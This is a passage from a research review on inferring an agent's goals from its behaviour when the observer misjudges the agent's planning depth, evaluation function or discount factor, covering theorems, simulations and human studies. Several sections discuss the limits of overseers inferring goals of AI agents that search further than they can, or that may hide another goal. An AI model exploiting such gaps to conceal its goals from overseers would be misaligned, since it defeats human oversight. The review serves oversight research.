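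They prove the same for errors in the dynamics. For example, an action might lead to one of two rooms. One reward function gives 10 in the first room and nothing in the second, while another gives 5 in both. If the observer thinks the rooms are equally likely, the action is worth 5 under both functions, so the observer can't tell them apart. If the real chance of reaching the first room is 0.6, the action is worth 6 under the first function and 5 under the second, and larger rewards would widen the gap.

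Small errors in the record of behaviour can be just as damaging. An agent that very slightly likes coins and one that very slightly dislikes them both act almost at random, so a small error in measuring how often they go left can make an observer mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model.

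The degree of noise remains the exception. An observer can estimate β along with the reward once it fixes the scale of the rewards by convention, which is necessary because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that in competitive games, such a convention lets the observer recover both if the data meet some conditions. No similar convention would make up for not knowing the planning depth.

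These worst-case results show that some badly wrong reward fits the behaviour, but they don't show that a given algorithm would choose it. In simulations by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, a wrong discount factor did little harm. Skalse and Abate object that Hong et al.'s analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward and measures error by the numerical difference between reward functions. By that measure, two functions with tiny values can be very close even if one is the negative of the other.

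Still, a choice between a waypoint and a goal leaves little room for elaborate potentials, which may explain why the simulated errors were mild. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. An observer with a short list of candidate goals is therefore safer than one that considers any reward function, provided the true goal is on the list.

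### What the theorems cover about limited search

Wrong discount factors are a stand-in for the case that matters most with AI agents, in which the observer misjudges how far the agent searches. One of the 2023 theorems applies directly to this case. An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is Boltzmann-rational can still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if the agent takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the truly best action most often, regardless of the pattern of its other mistakes.

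An agent with limited search fails this test when something beyond its search horizon would change the best action, unless a good evaluation function makes up for the missing depth. A short-sighted coin-seeker at the fork fails for this reason.

By this standard, a strong engine is a better subject for inverse planning than a weak one, because it chooses the best move more often. But the observer has to know which move is best under each candidate goal, and nobody can calculate that for most chess positions. The observer therefore has to use a limited search of its own, probably with a different depth and evaluation function from the engine's.

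The theorem doesn't extend to that observer, and neither do the theorems on wrong discount factors, because they apply to planners that ignore potentials. In the example of the room, a search that stops after the agent enters would count the gain of 900 and miss the loss of 1,000, unless its evaluation function included that loss.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, come closer. They allow a reward's weight to depend on its delay in any way. This includes "bounded planning", where rewards count in full up to a fixed horizon and not at all beyond it. This is a depth limit without an evaluation function.

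Agents of this kind can change their minds as time passes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with someone who divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. At the outset, the total value of the plan is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, the value of exercising for the later benefit is −16 + 15 = −1, so they now prefer to go home.

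A "naïve" agent buys a gym membership planning to exercise, then changes its mind and goes home. A "sophisticated" agent would foresee this change and never buy the membership, while a "resolute" one would keep to its original plan and exercise. An engine that searches to a fixed depth, makes a move and searches again is naïve in this sense. It plans as if it will follow the line it has found, but its next search reaches further along that line and may reject it.

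Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of an agent that plans a limited number of steps ahead can leave its reward too ambiguous to predict what an agent with the same reward but a different planning horizon would do. This holds even if the observer knows both horizons exactly. For example, someone who knew exactly how an agent behaves when it looks 5 steps ahead might be unable to predict its behaviour when it looks 30 steps ahead, even though its goal had not changed.

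How often this ambiguity arises depends on the horizons. It arises in nearly every environment if one agent considers only the immediate reward and the other looks further. For two longer horizons, such as 5 and 30, Skalse and Abate prove only that it arises in some environment, which may be an unusual one. They also restrict their results to tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, and they leave the case where the observer assumes the wrong horizon for future work.

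None of these theorems therefore covers an observer that searches 4 plies with one evaluation function while the agent searches 30 with another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combine their work on ambiguity and on wrong models in one framework, with tools for analysing other planner models. Someone could apply these tools to truncated search, but the results would depend on the evaluation function.

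### Why a shorter horizon can give better results

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that assuming too short a horizon sometimes improves inverse reinforcement learning. This may seem to contradict the results above, but the paper measures improvement by how well the inferred policy performs. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu infer a reward function and a discount factor together, then compute the best policy for that pair. Their loss is the value lost by following this policy instead of the expert's, measured with the expert's true reward function and discount factor.

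The loss from planning with an estimated reward and an assumed discount factor has a proven upper bound with two parts. One comes from estimating the reward with too little data, and it grows as the assumed discount factor rises, because a longer horizon allows more complicated policies. The other comes from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it shrinks to zero as the assumed value approaches the true one. An intermediate value can therefore give the lowest total.

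The limit explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With a true discount factor of 0.99 and an assumed one of 0.9, the limit's second part alone is 90 times the largest possible reward, while the greatest loss any policy could have is 100 times that reward. The experiments are stronger evidence. In four kinds of simulated grid, all with a true discount factor of 0.99, the inferred policy matched the expert's in the most states when the algorithm assumed a lower discount factor. The best assumed discount factor fell at first as the data increased, then rose again.

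Matching the expert's actions doesn't require finding the expert's goal. The greedy pair matches every action with a discount factor of zero. Similarly, when data were plentiful in the experiments, one of the two algorithms made few errors at very low discount factors, because it could reproduce the expert's behaviour state by state without looking ahead. A reward function inferred this way could work very well for imitating the agent but be little help in predicting what the agent would do if its search depth or environment changed.

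The theory's claim that a shorter horizon allows fewer policies also requires the candidate reward functions to agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. If they could disagree, the greedy pair would make every policy available at a discount factor of zero, and shortening the horizon would not reduce the number of policies.

### Several environments and several horizons

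A potential can go undetected in the reward only because it is tuned to one discount factor and, in many cases, to one set of dynamics, so observing the agent under different conditions can reveal it. When the reward depends only on the state and the action, the potential's contribution to it must be calculated from where each action leads. If the actions then lead somewhere else, the terms no longer cancel and the agent's behaviour changes. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity in this way, as Skalse and Abate report in their 2024 synthesis.

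Observing an agent in varied environments matters because a reward learned in one may not predict behaviour in another. Under the standard planner models, the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies if the agent's starting point is the only thing that changes. That guarantee does not hold if the dynamics or the discount factor change, even when the observer's planner model was correct. However, using several environments helps only if the observer already has a planner model and keeps it fixed across them. If the planner is completely unknown, the absurd planner-reward pairs fit every environment.

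Another way to expose a potential is to compare agents that share a goal but differ in patience. In the room example, the gain and the loss cancel for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, but an agent with a factor of 0.99 would stay away. Yao and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the behaviour of two noisily rational agents with different, known discount factors can determine their shared reward up to a constant. They then ask what happens when the discount factors are unknown.

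They reach their answer by counting equations. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, each additional agent adds 40 equations, one for every action in every state, but only 10 unknowns, the values of the states to that agent. With enough agents, most combinations of discount factors give equations that no reward function can satisfy. That is why so few discount factors could account for more than two agents in their simulations. When they tested every combination in steps of 0.01 for three agents in each of three small worlds, only the true values accounted for the agents.

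In the simplest of these worlds, observing two agents wasn't enough to recover their reward function. For every pair of discount factors Yao and colleagues tried, a different reward function, unique up to a constant, reproduced both agents' behaviour perfectly. About 40% of these functions led to large errors on new tasks. An observer who had fixed the wrong discount factors in advance would have found a unique reward function that fit perfectly, with no sign of the mistake.

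Even the result with three agents depends on a good deal of prior knowledge. The observer must know each agent's exact policy, the dynamics, the noise level, and that all the agents discount exponentially. Above all, it must know that they have the same goal. Yao and colleagues leave open the case where both goals and horizons vary. For agents that always choose the best action, their method recovered the order of the discount factors, from least to most patient, but not their exact values.

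Copies of one AI agent running with different search budgets might satisfy the assumption of a shared goal better than several people would. But they would differ in search depth rather than discount factor, and Yao and colleagues' equations don't describe an agent that stops its search early and relies on an evaluation function.

### What the agent believes

Even an observer that knows the discount factor and search depth may not know what the agent expects its actions to do. Someone who takes an umbrella on a dry day may like umbrellas or may expect rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes behaviour as the result of a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about how the world responds, and notes that an observer can't recover all three from behaviour without further restrictions. If the agent's beliefs are false, an observer that uses the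 true dynamics has the wrong planner model, and Skalse and Abate's result on wrong dynamics applies.

The observer can sometimes work in the other direction and infer beliefs from a known goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for an agent that can pursue many goals on request. The method repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals and uses its decisions to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. The estimate is more accurate when the agent can handle longer sequences of subgoals. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on sequences of 51 subgoals, the method can estimate a true probability of 0.5 to within about 0.11.

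Here, an agent's picture of the world is easier to recover from its behaviour if the agent is far-sighted. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals it can reach with its next action, its behaviour places no limits on what the transition probabilities might be. An overseer could in principle give a capable agent known goals, recover its picture of the world, and use that picture to infer what it wants when it acts on its own. This works only if the agent really pursues the goals it is given, which an overseer who suspects it of having another goal cannot assume.

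## Experiments on simulated agents with known goals

Simulations show how well an observer can infer goals from limited data in particular cases, while the theorems describe the worst case with unlimited data. Researchers give a simulated agent a goal, let it act, and check whether an observer program can work out the goal from the agent's actions. They can also change how the agent plans while keeping the observer's assumptions fixed, to measure how much a wrong model of the agent's planning worsens the observer's inferences.

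### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The most detailed tests of this kind use an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used it in 2020 to build their observer for agents with a random search budget.

Each time the agent plans, it examines states one by one and may give up after any of them. In the usual setting it carries on with probability 0.95 and stops the second time it gives up, so its average budget is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 states. The search itself is a noisy version of A*. Ordinary A* always continues from the state with the lowest value of f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), where c(s) is the cost of reaching state s and h(s, g) is the evaluation function's estimate of the remaining distance to goal g. The noisy version chooses a state with probability

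P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/κ)

The search follows A* closely when κ is small and less closely as κ grows. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the state it selected last.

In this model, the agent plans with some randomness but carries out even a bad plan faithfully. A Boltzmann agent can make a random mistake at any step, so an observer who assumes such an agent can dismiss a sudden about-turn as a mistake. Under SIPS, the same about-turn is strong evidence that the agent has made a new plan.

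SIPS inverts the planner with a particle filter, which approximates a probability distribution with a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle pairs a goal with a partial plan, and in the main accuracy tests SIPS starts with ten particles per goal. After each observed step, it moves every particle one step forward, running the planner only if the particle's plan has ended or doesn't cover the current state. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, given where the particle's plan led. If the plan turned left at a junction and the agent turned right, the particle loses most of its weight. A goal's estimated posterior probability is its particles' share of the total weight.

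If a few particles come to hold nearly all the weight, the observer resamples, copying high-weight particles and dropping low-weight ones. This can eliminate the true goal too early, so SIPS has an optional repair step. It proposes goals that seem close to the agent's current position, or replans from around the point where a particle's path diverged from the agent's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed this step for agents that backtracked or failed badly, but left it out of the accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

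### Accuracy against Bayesian IRL

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four simulated worlds. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys and Gems, the agent wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, it attacks up to ten computer servers, and the observer chooses among 20 sets of attacks.

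Some of the agents planned optimally, and others used the same bounded planner that SIPS assumes. The comparison method, Bayesian IRL, used the Boltzmann formula with action values computed in advance. The table shows the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first, given the first three-quarters of the agent's trajectory.

| World | Candidate goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
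|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in Doors, Keys and Gems and in Intrusion Detection because it was run with too little computation. Intrusion Detection has about 10³⁰ states, and the algorithm stopped after 250,000 updates, long before its values could settle. The version in the last column concentrated its updates on states in the test trajectories, which no real observer could know in advance. It ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four worlds, but SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability. In Block Words, the average was 0.90 for SIPS and 0.45 for this version of IRL.

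A supplementary test of Ramírez and Geffner's method, which recomputes the best plan for every goal at every step, complicates the case for modelling the agent's limits. Even when the agents used SIPS's bounded planner, this method ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did after three-quarters of the trajectory: 0.83 against 0.70 in Doors, Keys and Gems, and 1.00 against 0.80 in Intrusion Detection. The observer had the wrong model of the agent's planner, but compensated by using up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. An observer could not do this in chess, because nobody can compute the optimal plan.

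The older method also assumes that the agent can still reach its goal at every step. When an agent in the maze wasted its only key on the wrong door, the method returned to equal probabilities for all three gems, although it had already ruled one out. SIPS correctly inferred that the agent wanted the gem behind that door, since the door would look promising in a short search.

A small pilot study compared these inferences with people's. Eight people according to the main text, or five according to the supplement, watched ten trajectories in the maze, six of them with detours or failures, and judged the likely goal every six steps. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the IRL version that had advance knowledge. This supports SIPS as a model of how people interpret bounded agents, but it isn't evidence that SIPS would interpret a much stronger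 planner correctly.

### When the agent plans differently

To test this more directly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues kept the observer's model fixed and changed the agent. The scores below again show how often the true goal ranked first after three-quarters of the trajectory. The average budgets are derived from the paper's settings.

| Agent | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the observer's model (38 states) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
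| Average budget of 8 states | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Average budget of 18 states | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Average budget of 19 states, often stopping almost at once | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average budget of 76 states | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Noisier search | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Less noisy search | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Better evaluation function | 0.90 | not tested |
| Cruder evaluation function | not tested | 0.43 |
| Boltzmann agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
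| Optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The row for optimal planners looks reassuring. These agents found the best route however much search it took, while the observer still assumed they searched an average of 38 states. Accuracy was slightly higher than with matched agents in the maze and slightly lower in Block Words, but both differences were less than 0.1 and could easily be chance. The paper and its supplement report the matched setting several times, and its scores range from 0.70 to 0.83 in the maze and from 0.77 to 0.97 in Block Words.

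The supplement also varies the budget that the observer assumes. For agents with an average budget of 76 states, an observer that assumed 19 had an accuracy of 0.73 in the maze and 0.87 in Block Words. An observer that assumed the right budget scored 0.87 in the maze and 0.93 in Block Words. Underestimating the budget by a factor of four therefore did some harm at most, and far less than assuming the wrong depth did at the fork with the coins and the guard.

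One likely reason is that these worlds contain few situations where a longer search reverses the apparent purpose of an action. An agent that wants a gem eventually walks towards it, whether it planned the route in 19 steps of search or 76. Testing after three-quarters of the trajectory also helps, because much of the agent's purpose is visible by then. After one quarter, SIPS gave the true goal of an optimal agent in the maze an average probability of only 0.39, barely above its prior of one in three.

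The evaluation function had a much larger effect. In Block Words, the standard function estimates how many moves each part of the goal still needs, while the cruder one only counts the missing parts. An agent using the cruder function can't tell whether a move that completes no part of the goal has brought it any closer. The observer's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43 when it watched these agents but assumed they used the standard function.

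Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that part of this drop occurs because the agents themselves behave almost randomly. Readers can separate the two causes using the supplement, although it has 0.77 where the main text has 0.87.

| | Observer assumes the crude function | Observer assumes the standard function |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the crude function | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Agent uses the standard function | 0.33 | 0.77 |

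The observer did no better when it knew that the agent used the crude function (accuracy was 0.37), so most of the drop to 0.43 comes from behaviour that reveals little about any goal. In the bottom row, the agents are competent and their actions are informative, but an observer with the crude function identifies only a third of their goals. This observer probably can't simulate a competent attempt at any of the five words, so all five seem to predict the actions about equally badly.

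Of these tests, this one most resembles a spectator watching a chess engine. The agent knows which positions are promising, the observer doesn't, and the observer's accuracy falls by more than half. This single result comes from about 30 trajectories in one world, but it suggests that an observer of a strong agent should be at least as concerned with the agent's evaluation function as with the number of states it examines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether observers need good models of other agents' evaluation functions.

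They also say that inference can improve when the agent plans better than the observer assumes, citing the score of 0.90 for maze agents with a better distance estimate. But the supplement gives 0.80 for that mismatch, and 0.90 only when the observer has the better estimate too, so on those figures the mismatch didn't improve inference.

### Inferring the search budget

SIPS lets the budget vary from one plan to the next, but the distribution it comes from is fixed in advance. The latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues learns that distribution together with the reward. For an agent i with reward function R, the probability of an action is

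P(a | s) = Σ_b p(b | η_i) × π(a | s; R, b)

Here b is a search budget, η_i describes how often agent i uses each budget, and π(a | s; R, b) is the probability that a planner with budget b and reward R takes action a in state s. The sum weights the prediction for each budget by how often the agent uses that budget. The observer then chooses the R and η_i that make the observed actions most probable.

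Running a separate search for every budget would take a lot of computation. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still return an answer. Each stage builds on the one before, so a search to depth 20 has already passed through depths 1 to 19. The observer records what the agent would have done at each depth, so computing the sum over all budgets takes about as long as computing the term for the largest one.

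The saving is limited because the observer must still run the search up to the largest budget it considers, and repeat it for every reward function it tries. The method lets the observer account for uncertainty about the agent's budget with little extra computation, but it doesn't help an observer that lacks the compute to match that budget.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different reward. Each agent had a search budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used an evaluation function whose form the observer knew. The observer had to infer both the rewards and the budgets. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas estimates from a Boltzmann model did not differ meaningfully between the five agents.

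Predicting the agents' next moves was harder. The latent budget model was right 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps ahead and 5% for one that didn't search at all. The other three models did worse than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time because the agents moved in four directions.

Jacob and colleagues infer from the near-perfect budget estimates that the remaining errors come entirely from the rewards. If so, the observer can learn how far the agents searched and still misjudge their goals. The rewards may be harder to infer because an exit's influence on the evaluation function falls off exponentially with distance, so most moves provide little evidence about what a distant exit is worth. Some errors may also have been unavoidable, because the agents chose among their options partly at random.

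The same paper applies the method to human chess. Jacob and colleagues modelled players with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The latent budget model predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.64% for a fixed budget of 100 positions and 42.06% for a network that imitated players without searching. The inferred budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as one would expect if they measured real thinking.

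However, these results don't test goal recovery, because the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win and trained the value function on about six million moves before estimating any budgets. In another test, people described colours to a partner, and the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about the listener. The model barely differed from a Boltzmann model there, scoring 84.0% against 83.9% when the researchers grouped players by skill.

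*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) searches more systematically for settings in which an agent's behaviour reveals its planning depth. Its simulated agents pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree, then choose a path through it. They plan one, two or three steps ahead, and the observer knows how they value the rewards. The observer identified the right depth a third of the time in a tree with two levels, the same rate as guessing, and every time in a tree with five levels.

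That perfect score may rest on very few cases, since every score in the test is a multiple of one third. In a broader simulation with the same tree, the observer was right 69% of the time. Still, the comparison between trees supports the use of diagnostic states. The observer could not have told the three depths apart in the shallow tree, however long it watched, because agents at all three depths act the same way there.

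Kim and colleagues ran a similar check on simulated behaviour in November 2026. They held the policies for each depth fixed and tested whether their method could recover how much different agents changed their depth near a vehicle. The recovered ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the true one. This test also left out the hard part, which is inferring the reward at the same time. Kim and colleagues write that inferring a reward together with a depth that varies by situation "remains underexplored".

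### Assuming too short or too long a horizon

An observer that can't infer the horizon has to assume one, and assuming one that is too long has different effects from assuming one that is too short. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. The robot sees only the result of her actions, such as an intact vase standing where she could easily have knocked it over, and infers that she probably cares about vases.

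The robot considers the sequences of actions that could have led to the present state, then looks for the reward function that makes this state most likely. It assumes that Alice, the agent whose reward it is inferring, is noisily rational, acts for T steps, and plans to the end of them. The robot combines the inferred reward with an explicit instruction, such as to go to a purple door. Shah and colleagues varied the T that the robot assumed and measured how well it then served Alice's true reward.

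When the assumed T was too short, the robot learned little about what Alice wanted, because one or two actions could have served many goals.

When T was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid, because an unbroken vase is stronger evidence of care after a hundred steps than after ten. But the robot underestimated how much Alice cared about the things she actively wanted. In one room, she had picked two apples and put them in a basket. If she had a hundred steps to pick more, picking only two suggests that she hardly cares about apples.

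Another room had a toy train that runs for ten steps on a battery. The robot found the train running and one battery gone. With an assumed T of 100, the only explanation was that Alice had waited until step 98 to replace the battery, which fits no sensible reward function. The robot performed worse as a result, as it had with the apples.

Shah and colleagues found that in both directions the robot's performance fell gradually towards what it would have achieved by following its instruction and ignoring Alice's preferences. The error at the fork was much worse, since an observer that assumed too little depth became almost certain of the wrong goal. This is partly because T in their experiment sets both how far Alice looks ahead and how long she has been acting, so a shorter horizon also leaves the robot with fewer actions to misread. The observer at the fork saw every action and had to explain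 all of them while assuming the agent had too little foresight.

An overseer with a long record of a deep planner's actions is more like the observer at the fork. Shah and colleagues warn that their result may be specific to small grids. People often make long plans with many parts, and a robot that assumed too short a horizon might infer bad rewards from only part of a plan.

### Longer lists of goals and cheaper observers

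The SIPS tests and the maze with five exits are easier than inferring an AI agent's goals, because the observer chooses among at most 20 goals or estimates five numbers, and a correct answer is always available. If an agent in a maze with three gems wanted to collect keys for their own sake, an observer with only the gems on its list would still name a gem, perhaps with great confidence. Short lists also leave out the complicated reward functions that cause most of the difficulty in the theorems.

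In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended SIPS to Block Words puzzles with 145 to 807 possible words. The observer proposes words from the letters already in place, rather than starting with the full list, and uses inverse planning to discard those that the agent's actions make unlikely. If an agent has stacked the letters i, n and k, "pink" is an obvious guess. If it then puts a t on top of the p, "pink" becomes unlikely, since the agent would have to take the t off again to use the p. The method was about as accurate as comparing every word, with a fraction of the computation.

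The proposals work because English spelling is predictable and every goal is in the dictionary, but an overseer has no comparable list of what an AI agent might want. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) goes further by letting the observer write small programs that describe a robot's subgoals, their order and spatial constraints. The usual task is still to rank a given list of goals. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) defines the problem that way, although many of the methods it surveys replace the planner with learned predictions.

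The other restriction is the amount of computation the observer needs. In the SIPS and maze experiments, the observer could easily run the agent's planner many times because the search budgets were only a few dozen states. The planning approach in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) computes two optimal plans for each candidate goal, so an observer with 20 candidate goals has to solve 40 planning problems. This is feasible only where the observer can plan at least as well as the agent.

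Some recent methods don't use a planner. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is given a goal and a set of beliefs. This makes the method easy to apply to new situations, but the estimate depends on how well the language model can work out the action's consequences. If the model can't find the continuation behind a far-sighted pawn push, it will rate the push as unlikely under every goal. The observer's foresight is still limited, and the limit is harder to measure than a planner's search depth.

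*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out goals as well. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs, favoring shorter ones, and predicts the next action from the best of them. The test agents included ten hand-written programs in a grid world, some of which used A* search, and language-model agents doing household tasks. ROTE's predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of competing methods.

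Predicting an agent this well can be useful, but it may not reveal the agent's goal. A program that maps each observation to an action is like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which returns the observed behaviour whatever the reward. The program may also stop working in situations it doesn't cover. ROTE assumes that behaviour follows fairly simple routines. Jha and colleagues chose this assumption for everyday actions such as waiting at a crossing, but a strong chess engine's moves are unlikely to have a description much shorter than the engine's own search.

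### Agents that search further than the observer

The most useful test for oversight would give an agent a known goal and far more search than the observer can do, then score the observer on the goal it infers. Existing experiments only partly match this test. The optimal agents in the SIPS study could search as much as they needed, but their worlds were simple enough that a short search would find similar routes. The agents with an average budget of 76 states had four times the budget the observer assumed. In the grid experiments of *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the expert was more far-sighted than the observer assumed, but the researchers counted matching actions, which a wrong reward can also produce.

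An overseer may face a gap much larger than fourfold. If an observer can examine 1,000 positions per move and the engine it watches examines 100 million, the engine searches 100,000 times as many. The small loss of accuracy at a factor of four is a poor basis for predicting accuracy at that gap. The extra search probably seldom changed what the agent did in the maze, whereas a chess engine searches more positions in order to find a different move.

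## Studies of people as planners and as observers of planners

Researchers let the simulated agents search at most a few dozen states, partly to resemble human planning. Studies of people show how far they look ahead when they plan and what they assume about how others plan. Those assumptions matter when a person has to interpret an AI agent without a program's help.

### How far ahead people plan

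*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured planning depth with a version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so players have plenty to look ahead to, but its rules are simple enough for a program to model how people choose moves.

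The researchers fitted a search program to each player's moves. The program scores a position by adding up weighted counts of certain patterns of pieces. It then builds a tree of continuations, repeatedly extending the line that looks best for both sides and discarding moves that score badly. To make human-like mistakes, it adds noise to the scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the finished tree, counted in plies.

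The fitted depths were between 4 and 6 plies. When 30 people played over five sessions, their average depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' evaluation of positions didn't improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, both depth and evaluation improved with experience.

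Van Opheusden and colleagues knew that every player was trying to win, and they used the moves to infer how deeply each player searched. Unlike the observer at the fork, they could tell a deep search from a good evaluation function in this richer game, as long as players relied on patterns that the program included. A player who recognised some other pattern might still look like a deeper planner.

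Other measurements support the method. Players' estimated depth was greater with 20 seconds per move than with 5. The squares the program searched partly matched the squares people looked at (average correlation 0.54). Thirty observers who knew the game tried to tell the program's play from people's after watching about nine moves, and were right only 55.4% of the time.

The increase in planning depth with expertise is more certain than the estimated depth of 4 to 6, which is higher than players' own accounts and earlier estimates suggest. The program often keeps searching after its choice is settled, whereas people tend to stop. Adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimate, but researchers can't tell from players' moves exactly when they stop searching. The estimate may also not apply to harder games. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, calls the game used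 in it "relatively simple".

### One reward and several depths

People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim and colleagues' method (November 2026) allows for this by mixing policies of different depths that share one reward function. A policy with depth h adds up the discounted rewards over the next h steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. The depths were 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians and ranged from 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers.

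The method has to deal with the potentials that make rewards ambiguous. Over h steps, a potential Φ adds the following to the total reward:

γʰ Φ(s_{t+h}) − Φ(s_t)

The first term depends on the state where the lookahead ends, so a potential Φ would act as a second evaluation function inside the reward. Kim and colleagues therefore set Φ to zero. This keeps the reward separate from the estimate of later value, but it assumes something about what people want that their behaviour doesn't confirm.

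A version with a single fixed depth correctly predicted 61.0% of the actions of 52 pedestrians and 65.4% of those of 47 drivers. The full method, which mixes depths, correctly predicted 64.7% and 71.8%. For pedestrians, most of the gain over standard IRL seems to come from limiting the depth, while for drivers most of it seems to come from mixing depths.

Better prediction doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right. Behaviour cloning, which learns to copy actions without inferring a reward, was the most accurate method for pedestrians, at 68.9%. It reached 79.4% for drivers, but a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well for them.

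Kim and colleagues' method and standard IRL inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly more closely, or no more closely. Most of the extra accuracy therefore probably came from a better description of how people plan. The agreement supports the inferred rewards only if the two methods don't share an error, and they could, because both rest on the same general approach.

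Kim and colleagues suggest testing the inferred depth by putting people under time pressure. This could also test the inferred reward, because a reward that describes what someone wants should still predict their actions when they have less time to plan. The depth estimates need more work first, because the estimated change in drivers' depth near the car ahead was only weakly reproducible from one training run to the next.

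A fixed horizon can be enough for some predictions. Barnes and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, used receding-horizon inverse planning to predict route choice in Google Maps. A receding-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, acts, and plans again from its new position. With a horizon of ten steps, this method predicted routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon.

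### What people expect other players to do

An observer of a game needs some idea of what a player with a given goal would do next. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied these expectations in games that were new to people. They designed 121 two-player games by varying the rules of noughts and crosses. Some had larger boards or longer winning rows, some gave one player an extra opening move, and in some the player who completed a row lost.

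About 1,100 people took part in four separate groups. Before anyone played, 238 people judged how likely each side was to win and 246 judged how much fun the games would be. Another 302 played a selection of the games once each, and 314 watched videos of those matches.

Collins and colleagues explain the results with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer, which looks just one move ahead. An earlier version, by Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, calculates the value of placing a piece on a square as

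V = 2^(1 − d) + 2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂)

Here d is the square's distance from the centre, scaled from 0 to 1. n₁ is the length of the longest unblocked row the move would give the player, and n₂ is the length of the longest row it would deny the opponent, minus 0.5 because people tend to favour attack over defence. Making a row of three adds 8 to a move's value, while stopping the opponent from making one adds about 5.7. The model gives extra weight to moves that win or prevent an immediate loss. It then picks a move at random, with higher-valued moves much more likely to be picked.

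The researchers compared this one-step model with random play and with an "Expert Gamer" that looks about five moves ahead and uses a more sophisticated evaluation function. The one-step model explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements about who would win, against 65% for the expert model and 47% for random play. Because people disagreed with one another, no model could be expected to explain much more than 82%. The one-step model was also better at predicting the 9,892 moves people made, typically giving the chosen move about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model did.

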